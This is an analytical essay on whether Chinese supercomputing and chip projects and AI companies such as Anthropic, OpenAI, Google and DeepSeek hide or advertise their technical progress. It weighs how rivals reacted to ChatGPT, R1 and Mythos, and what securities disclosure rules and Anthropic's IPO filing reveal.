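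A more bureaucratic explanation is that LineShine received no government money, so its designers felt free to submit it. Dongarra heard this in China, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. It is a little hard to believe, since a national supercomputing centre helped design the machine and houses it. But if it is true, the ban on submitting state-funded machines may still be in force. In the November 2026 ranking, LineShine kept first place and Germany's JUPITER came fifth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). JUPITER had reached exactly 1 exaflop in June. OceanLight, at a reported 1.05 exaflops, would probably have ranked above JUPITER, so OceanLight was evidently still unlisted. China had 18 machines on the November list, down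 from 173 in the spring of 2022.

LineShine's success soon led Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy expert at the University of California, to call for stronger American controls on ordinary processors, which he described as a loophole in the rules. He also suspected that China was advertising the machine to persuade the world that export controls don't work. LineShine came only fourth on a test closer to AI work, with less than half El Capitan's speed, and Goodrich said the largest American AI companies had far more powerful machines that they never submit for ranking.

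China could also have had reason to fear faster American research. World Trade Scanner reports that the US Department of Energy and other agencies have regularly pointed to powerful Chinese and Japanese machines when arguing for more money. A Chinese claim to the exascale record in 2021 would have come too late to affect Frontier, which was nearly finished, but might have brought more money for its successors. Yet the Chinese scientists and newspapers that explain the silence cite sanctions and hardly mention this risk.

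### Chips and chipmaking machines

China has been even more secretive about the machines that make advanced chips. The most advanced of these machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to China. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. That December, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that Chinese engineers had already built a prototype by April, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

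China had announced its goal of making its own chips but kept this project secret, according to StratNews Global. The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines that the Chinese bought second-hand. If foreign governments had known this earlier, they could have tried to stop the trade, which would be a good reason for secrecy. But no published document gives the motive, and China also had ordinary reasons to hide the project, since former employees of Western companies were helping to copy a foreign machine. China was years behind in this technology, so it was hiding how fast it was catching up.

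Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of this work, has been quiet about its own chips too. In August 2023, it began selling a phone without holding a launch event or explaining where the processor came from. Because anyone could buy the phone, the analysis firm TechInsights was able to take it apart within days. It found that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer under American restrictions, had made the chip with a more advanced process than those restrictions were meant to allow.

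A company that doesn't name its suppliers can also look more advanced than it is. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited another TechInsights study, which found critical parts from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea in Huawei's leading AI chip. The committee, which favours strict export controls, wrote that Huawei had been less willing to acknowledge this. So when a Chinese developer doesn't name its manufacturer, it could be protecting a Chinese factory that is better than Americans think, or hiding its dependence on a foreign one. Either explanation could fit LineShine's processors.

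### AI companies that want attention

Chinese AI companies often reveal what their technology can do, contrary to Deng's advice to hide one's abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. It also published a paper on how R1 was trained, along with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could download and run it. Other Chinese companies have continued to publish weights. A company can't understate the abilities of a model that thousands of outsiders have tested, although it may have a better model that it hasn't released.

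These companies need attention more than a state laboratory does because they have to win customers and programmers from better-known American competitors. Releasing model weights for free is a cheap way to do that. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that publishing research also helps to attract talent. A government-funded supercomputing centre with a few hundred scientific users gets mostly prestige from a public record.

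Yet AI companies also depend on imported technology, so fame is risky for them. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After R1 came out, members of Congress called for tighter controls on chip sales to China. In November 2026, the Trump administration added rules against remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Until then, Chinese companies could use chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

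A Chinese AI company subject to American export controls has reason to boast about its models while saying little about its chips. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which American rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 more powerful chips and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. He gave no proof. If he was right, DeepSeek concealed chip supplies that the American government could cut off, even as it publicized the achievement most likely to alarm its American competitors.

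## Have visible advances in AI made rivals speed up, and have companies held back because of it?

Three AI advances have been visible enough to test how rivals react to a competitor's success: ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022; DeepSeek's R1; and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Each alarmed rivals, but it is harder to find evidence that they spent more than they would have anyway. Anthropic has said that it held back a model in 2022 because it feared setting off a race.

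### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google learned from ChatGPT that the public would rush to use a chatbot even if it made mistakes. It could hardly have learned this until somebody released a product. ChatGPT taught it little about the technology, because Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying modern chatbots, and the company already had a chatbot called LaMDA.

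Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. Citing a memo and an audio recording, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. By January 2023, it had called in its founders and planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. It introduced its chatbot, Bard, in early February. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* cites a Bloomberg report in which one employee said, "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall."

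The spending came later. The table shows capital spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, on things like data centres, servers and offices, according to TickerLeague, a financial data site.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31.5 | |
| 2023 | 32.3 | +2% |
| 2024 | 52.5 | +63% |
| 2025 | 91.5 | +74% |

In the year after the code red, Alphabet's total capital spending hardly grew. The company may have moved money from offices to servers, and data centres take a long time to plan and build, so part of the jump in 2024 could be a delayed response to ChatGPT. But by then Google also had paying customers for AI and several more competitors, which could also explain the increase. The reorganisation is good evidence that ChatGPT made Google speed up, while the spending figures are much weaker evidence.

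In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, which gives a rough idea of how much the company sped up (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google's Gemini surges*). He has an obvious interest in saying that Google was close behind, but the claim is believable because Google already had LaMDA.

In December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. He also told staff that a new model would come out the following week and had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI can't have built that model in two weeks, so Gemini 3 could at most have affected when OpenAI released it. A new release soon after a rival's success is therefore poor evidence that the success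 sped up the research.

### The American response to R1

R1 was different because it showed that a laggard, DeepSeek, had nearly caught up. In Grossman and Shapiro's model of a race, a leader works harder when its rival draws level. But R1 also suggested that a good model might need less computing power than American companies were buying, which was a reason to spend less. Investors first took it that way, and on 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

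American companies kept spending after R1. In early February, Alphabet announced that it would invest $75 billion in 2025, when Wall Street had expected $58 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google expects 2025 capex to surge to $75bn*. Alphabet's finance chief attributed the spending to customer demand, although the timing looks like a response to R1. She said the company had ended 2024 with "more demand than we had available capacity", CIO Dive reported. Alphabet had also begun work on 11 data centre regions over the previous year.

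Other large commitments were made too early to be a response to R1. Microsoft announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centres more than two weeks before R1's release. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, the day after the release, but they must have been negotiating it for months. R1 evidently didn't make these companies cut back, but whether it made them spend more is much less clear.

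In response to R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and the company released a small reasoning model, o3-mini, at the end of January. But he had already said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away.

Some Americans wanted to slow DeepSeek down instead of working faster themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for technology sanctions on China, particularly after R1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, including their foreign operations. The models of research races leave out attempts to slow a rival, just as they leave out war. For a laggard that depends on imported technology, such attempts may be more dangerous than rivals speeding up.

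### The Chinese response to Mythos

Anthropic did almost the opposite of hiding a lead when it announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 as a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities. It didn't release the model to the public, but let companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft use it for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing. One Chinese technology commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, wrote that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

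The reaction in China was strong, at least in words. An anonymous security researcher said that if Anthropic's account was true, half the people working in internet security should jump into a river, though he later said he was exaggerating. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC warned that the technological gap might widen. Chinese companies couldn't join Project Glasswing, so they would have to find and fix weaknesses in widely used software on their own. Part of the alarm was therefore about being shut out, and Anthropic could have reduced it by sharing its findings more widely.

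By August, Chinese officials feared that the United States could use such models as offensive weapons. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) contrasts this private anxiety with China's public campaign for open and cheap AI. Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Standard as *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. Officials were preparing countermeasures in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. These included sanctions on American AI companies but no extra research.

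Chinese spending did rise after the announcement. In May, the TikTok owner ByteDance raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion (about $30 billion), according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). A person familiar with the plan attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and to higher memory chip prices. As a hypothetical example, if memory made up a third of the original budget and its price rose by half, the same amount of memory would cost 27 billion yuan more, about two-thirds of the increase.

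In June, the Chinese government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years, according to Bloomberg's sources. Constantin (2026) reports in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that the plan would require Chinese suppliers to provide at least 80 percent of the core technology. This requirement fits China's long-standing wish to do without American chips at least as well as it fits alarm about one American model. The plan comes to about $59 billion a year, less than two-thirds of what Alphabet alone spent in 2025.

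An even larger programme, the Six Networks, would cost more than $5 trillion by 2030. But it includes water pipes and logistics as well as computing, and it is part of China's latest Five-Year Plan, according to China Money Network's *China's Trillion-Dollar Investment in Six Networks for AI Era* (2026). The Communist Party adopted its proposals for that plan in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

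The best evidence of a direct response is a model ByteDance was training in August. It had as many as 10 trillion parameters, which could put it close to Mythos in size, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion. ByteDance may have chosen the size after hearing about Mythos, but Chinese companies were already making their models bigger, and nobody has published when ByteDance decided.

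Other Chinese progress came too soon to owe much to Mythos. In June, a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks by itself, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Its developers had probably done most of the work before April. By August, China's whole AI industry seemed to be pushing harder to match the leading American models, according to Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026), but it had been catching up for years and would probably have looked much the same without Mythos.

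Chinese companies may also have been unable to speed up much because they lacked chips. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, they compete mainly on efficiency, getting people to adopt AI and building it into physical products, partly because of these shortages and partly because the government wants it. A company that already uses every chip it can get may be alarmed by a rival's advance without spending more. It might instead change what it researches, which is harder for outsiders to see.

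Fear of a leader can also keep people in a race they dislike. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that AI would probably match his own specialised programming within a year. He kept working because other companies would build such systems anyway, and because he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes overwhelming support for him in Chinese technology forums. Liu resembles the fearful state in the earlier example, which dreads the leader's victory so much that it enters a race it will probably lose. But he objected to Anthropic being ahead, so a quieter announcement of Mythos would probably not have changed his mind.

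### Why Anthropic held back its first Claude

In 2022, Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people, founded the year before by former OpenAI staff. It had a chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it didn't put Claude on the market until March 2023.

Anthropic's earliest public explanation is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out that same month. The company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it generally didn't publish research that made AI more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it tried to be careful about demonstrations too. It had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

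This comes close to saying that the company hid its lead to avoid alarming rivals. If it had only been waiting for Claude to become safe enough, it would have had no reason to mention how far Claude was ahead of what the public could already use. That gap mattered because it determined how much a release would add to the pressure on other companies.

In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo writes that Anthropic finished training its model in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, but continued safety tests and held it back because Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in 2026, Amodei said the company had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to make such systems safe. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he thought the race had started,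 so Anthropic could release its own model.

All these explanations came after ChatGPT's release, and they make the company look good. Still, they are consistent with each other, and the 2023 version already contains the main idea. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to release Claude. Perrigo writes that waiting probably cost it billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks it "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". By late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. It is uncertain how many of them Anthropic could have won, since a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve even a few million.

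Anthropic was withholding a product more than hiding its work. It kept publishing safety research, so its competitors knew it had large models to experiment on. If people at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was, they would have felt some pressure to hurry even though customers couldn't use Claude yet. Withholding a model prevents a public craze, but it avoids putting pressure on rivals only if they don't know about the model.

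### Google's restraint before 2023

Google had held back a chatbot too, and for longer. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether this had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to CNBC's account in Entrepreneur. Gizmodo also reports that executives feared mistakes would damage the brand. Chatbots could mix fiction with fact and produce biased or abusive text. Pichai said in 2025 that the chatbot had still had many problems at the time and that people wouldn't have accepted such a product from Google.

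Google also had a financial reason to hold back a chatbot, which its executives were less eager to mention. Advertising brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an ad. Reinganum's argument about established firms applies here, because much of what a Google chatbot earned would have replaced revenue the company already had.

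None of these reasons is a fear of starting a race. Google hadn't hidden LaMDA either, and the chatbot became famous in the summer of 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. OpenAI could therefore know that Google had a capable chatbot and was reluctant to release it, which may have made a quick launch more attractive.

Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot in 2022, kept it from the public, and released one within four months of ChatGPT's release. Those releases don't show whether either company had waited to avoid a race or out of commercial caution, because ChatGPT weakened both reasons for waiting. Anthropic could no longer prevent a race by holding back, and Google had seen the public forgive a chatbot's mistakes and might now lose users by staying out. But commercial caution explains Anthropic's delay less well than Google's, because Anthropic had no advertising business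 to protect and not much of a brand.

### What the delay gained

Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months". If Claude was ready in the summer of 2022, that is about the most the world could have gained, since ChatGPT came out that November. It would have gained less if Claude had attracted less attention than ChatGPT did, which is quite possible for an unknown company's product. Pichai's estimate for Google is also a few months. If both are right, several companies were so close to releasing a chatbot that no single one could have advanced or delayed the race by much more than a few months.

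A leading company has less reason to hold back a chatbot when more rivals could release one. Suppose each rival would do so after 12 months on average, with the same chance at every moment and independently of the others. If there is one rival, a leader that holds back delays the first release by 12 months on average. If there are four, the average delay is only 3 months. The leader gives up its chance to be first in either case.

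Critics can reasonably conclude from this that one company's restraint is futile when others are free to release their own systems. Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. He told Perrigo he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

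However, a delay of a few months may have been worthwhile. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic could not know that OpenAI would release ChatGPT that autumn, or that it would be such a success. Given what it knew, Anthropic was giving up an uncertain commercial advantage for an uncertain delay. Its growth since then also shows that holding back did not stop it from competing later.

The delay may also have hurt safety, because avoiding alarm among rivals usually also means avoiding alarm among the people who could regulate them all. ChatGPT made governments pay attention to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and in July 2023 he testified about them to the US Senate. If an earlier release had started the race a few months sooner, it might have started that discussion sooner too.

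### From holding back to leading

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable publicly available AI system at the time. The release disappointed people who had taken the 2022 decision as a promise to stay out of the race. Critics told TIME that building such models increased dangerous competitive pressure, regardless of the safety research the company did with them.

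Anthropic hadn't quite promised to stay behind its rivals. In *Core views on AI safety*, it argued that some safety research is possible only on the largest models, and that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also needed to raise large sums from investors, which would have been hard if it withheld its best models. Amodei expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from at most $300 million for Claude 3 to about $1 billion for models trained in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the next generation.

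Amodei's main defence is that leading gives a company influence. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. For example, he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

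There is some evidence that AI companies influence their rivals' safety practices, but not all of it suggests that a company must lead to do so. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy of not releasing models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. OpenAI was clearly ahead when Anthropic published its policy, about six months before Claude 3. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can start a race to the top without leading, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

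By 2026, critics had more objections to Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also objected that it had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei described influence from the frontier as "hugely more effective". He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, called the computing deals ordinary business and agreed that the company could have handled some of the other matters better. He listed delaying Mythos among the costly decisions made for safety.

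A month later, in an essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei acknowledged the difficulty with his own strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He didn't estimate the size of either effect. The evidence from Google and ByteDance doesn't provide an estimate either, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without a leader to catch up with.

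Anthropic still holds models back, but it no longer seems to do so to hide its lead. It kept Claude off the market in 2022 and was careful about demonstrating what it could do. When it kept Mythos off the market in 2026, it told the world, including China, how powerful the model was.

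## Why do AI companies advertise progress that may alarm their rivals?

Most frontier AI companies need so much outside money that they have accepted the risk of alarming rivals by advertising their progress. A company can seldom control who hears such news. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the news reached investors, customers and job applicants as well as competitors in China.

### Telling investors without telling rivals

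In *Innovation and Communication* (1983), Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled a firm that has valuable research and needs money to continue it. Investors won't take the firm's word, so it has to show them some of what it knows, and its rivals can use whatever it shows. But the firm doesn't have to show everything. Because disclosure helps rivals, a firm with little knowledge in reserve can't give away as much as a firm with a lot, so investors can estimate how much a firm knows from the part it reveals.

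Partial disclosure protects a firm against theft better than it avoids alarming rivals. A rival that reads the publication doesn't get the knowledge the firm withheld, but it can estimate the firm's progress just as investors can.

Instead of advertising its results, a private company can show them to a few investors who promise to keep them confidential. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with no product and almost no publications. But few founders have his reputation, and some investors are also competitors, such as Google, which owns part of Anthropic and develops rival models.

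Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, studied when an established firm discloses news about how profitable its market is. The firm wants investors to value it highly, but a possible competitor is deciding whether to enter the market. Good news raises the firm's value but attracts the competitor, and bad news does the opposite. If the competitor would stay out without any news, a firm with good news may keep quiet. But if the competitor is inclined to enter, a firm with bad news will publish it to deter the competitor. Silence then suggests good news, so a firm can no longer hide good news by keeping quiet. The threat of competition can therefore lead to more disclosure.

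The AI industry looks more like the second case. The big American and Chinese companies already think the market is worth entering, so hiding strong demand would keep few of them out. A company might still gain by hiding a particular technical lead, depending on how much money it needs to raise.

Suppose an AI company has an unreleased model much better than the one it sells. It needs $10 billion to carry on, and with that money it would be worth $100 billion. Investors who know only about the public model would value the company at $50 billion. If the company announces the better model, a rival will speed up, and the company will be worth $95 billion instead.

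Suppose an AI company worth $100 billion, including the $10 billion it is raising from investors, must decide whether to announce a new model. If it stays silent, the investors want a fifth of the company for their money, and the existing owners keep shares worth $80 billion. If it announces the model, the rival's response reduces the company's value to $95 billion, but the investors accept shares worth $10 billion, and the owners keep $85 billion. The owners should therefore announce the model.

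Now suppose the company already has $8 billion of the money and has to raise only $2 billion. If it stays silent, the owners give up 4 percent and keep $96 billion. If it announces the model, they keep $93 billion, so they should stay silent. With these numbers, announcing the model leaves the owners better off only if the company has to raise more than $5 billion.

### What companies have claimed, and what happened

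Frontier companies have been raising much more than that. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At a valuation 10 percent lower, Anthropic would have had to give investors about three-quarters of a percentage point more of the company for the same money, a stake worth about $7 billion at the actual valuation. Even a small improvement in investors' opinion can therefore make it worthwhile to advertise progress that alarms rivals considerably.

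Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Two weeks later, he complained about hype on social media, said that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Bold forecasts may please investors, but customers who expect too much will be disappointed with the next product.

Mathematical results are a convenient way for a company to advertise a model it hasn't released. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and that it wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for months. Outsiders could check the proofs without learning how OpenAI had trained the model. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, so OpenAI had no lead to hide, and staying silent would have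 made it look behind.

Other claims have been wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted his post. By January 2026, AI systems had actually solved some open Erdős problems, and they have since solved much harder ones, so a rival that treated Weil's false claim as a forecast would have been right to expect such progress.

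Amodei's forecasts about programming were also premature. In March 2025, he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. That October, he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it wasn't true of the software industry. A year later, Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It used this much vaguer wording in a document that investors can sue over. Altman went further in October 2025, when he announced a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

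Companies have also underestimated their own growth. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026. By May 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). This probably wasn't deliberate understatement, because a company that secretly expected such growth would have ordered more computing power in advance. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company has admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

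### What securities law makes a company reveal

A company that sells shares to the public must give investors much more than forecasts. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission draft paperwork for a public share offering. The announcement gave no accounts, share price or number of shares. The law restricts how a company can promote its shares while it prepares an offering, so a company's silence in those months may just be legal caution.

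The SEC lets a company keep drafts of its registration statement private until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October, exactly 15 days before its presentations began on 10 November. Rivals therefore had to wait almost five months to see the details.

The registration statement must include audited accounts and describe the business, its main risks and known trends likely to affect its results. Investors can sue if it misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event is uncertain, American courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter.

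No rule specifically requires a company to list its unreleased models, publish their test scores or explain how it trained them. The company can also black out some confidential terms in the contracts it files, if they aren't material. But it may have to mention an internal model that is important enough, for instance if it already knows the model will transform its sales or cause large losses.

A company takes less legal risk by staying silent about a lead than by understating it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against securities fraud, though a misleading half-truth can. A stricter rule on omissions applies to registration statements. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks, because they had sold before the merger became public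 and missed a higher price. A listed AI company that claimed its best model was the one on sale, while using a much better one internally, might face a similar suit.

Going public also makes it harder for a company to share news with investors without rivals learning it. A listed company generally can't give important information to selected investors unless it also publishes it or they agree to keep it confidential. Investors who agree usually can't trade on the information.

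### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The document also showed competitors its business in detail. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amendment of 2 November put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

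Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because they weren't in the October version of its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare full accounts and expected them in the next amendment. The results appeared a week after the first filing, so Anthropic apparently just needed more time.

The amendment also contains an unusually direct hint about models that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The sentence is in the section on risks because meeting the definition would bring extra safety requirements. But investors could read it as very good news, and rivals as a warning that Anthropic was about to speed up, though it reveals nothing that would help them copy the models.

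The filing is even less reassuring to rivals on competition. Mowshowitz reads its central business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that the company won't deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities unless the whole industry does. Mills points to Anthropic's admission in the filing that capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures.

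Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release, but asks whether that authority would last if the company missed a revenue target. The founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the board, so ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force a release. The computing contracts may put more pressure on the company, since some require minimum payments even if it has too few customers. Those payments make it harder to keep a profitable model internal.

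None of this deterred investors. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) expected to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, it set the price at $83 and sold 956 million, raising about $79 billion before fees.

### Are warnings of danger a kind of marketing?

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. A company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also claiming that the model is powerful. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but one that could pay off in the long run.

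Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, but its revenue also rose, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. That revenue growth gave investors good reason to pay more for the company even if they ignored Mythos.

One reply to critics who call the warnings advertising is that warnings invite regulation, which a company would normally want to avoid. Anthropic has also made choices that cost it money, which makes advertising a less likely motive. In a response reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei lists its support for a California AI safety law, its strict safeguards against biological misuse, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He admits that people could find an ulterior motive for each choice. Anthropic also refused to give the Defense Department blanket permission to use its models for any lawful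 purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

An article on the website The State of AI argues that warnings in a share prospectus deserve more weight than earlier ones, because the company is legally liable for them. Anthropic's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors can't easily sue over a risk they were told about, so the section's length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's managers are.

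Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that to make Anthropic sound like a normal business, the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If Anthropic believed that fear helped sell shares, it would probably have emphasized the danger more in a document meant to sell them.

Anthropic has also weakened some of its safety promises as it has raised more money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, justified the change by arguing that it made little sense to promise to stop while competitors carried on. The timing makes it look as though the company sacrifices less by issuing warnings, though it doesn't show that investors demanded the change.

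In September, when Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus, it advertised that its new models would interrupt 85 percent fewer medical and biology questions. OpenAI, which was at an earlier stage of preparing its own share sale, warned customers that its safeguards might block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The contrast suggests that Anthropic was courting customers with convenience rather than fear, but the evidence comes from a single round of product releases.

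When a company warns about its own model, the warning can spur rivals whether or not they think it is sincere. If a rival believes the model is as powerful as the warning implies, it has the same reason to speed up as if the company had boasted.

### Who could afford to understate progress?

A laboratory inside a large company can show its results privately to the parent company's managers and get money from the parent's other businesses. Google DeepMind has this advantage because Alphabet's advertising business is so profitable. But even Google may not be able to ignore investors, since in June 2026 it was planning to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

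A state project has no shares or products to advertise. The Manhattan Project didn't need publicity to attract scientists either, because it could recruit them through personal contacts and appeals to wartime duty. A government building AI secretly in peacetime would have to compete for researchers with companies that pay very well and let them talk about at least some of their work.

Anthropic can keep quiet about its progress more easily now than it could as a startup. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share sale, so it should have had roughly $210 billion afterwards. In the earlier example, a company with plenty of cash did better by hiding its unreleased model. But $210 billion is less than a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and most of the rest will have to come from customers or new investors. It could keep quiet about an internal model for a while,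 but it can hardly understate what its products can do while asking customers to pay for them.

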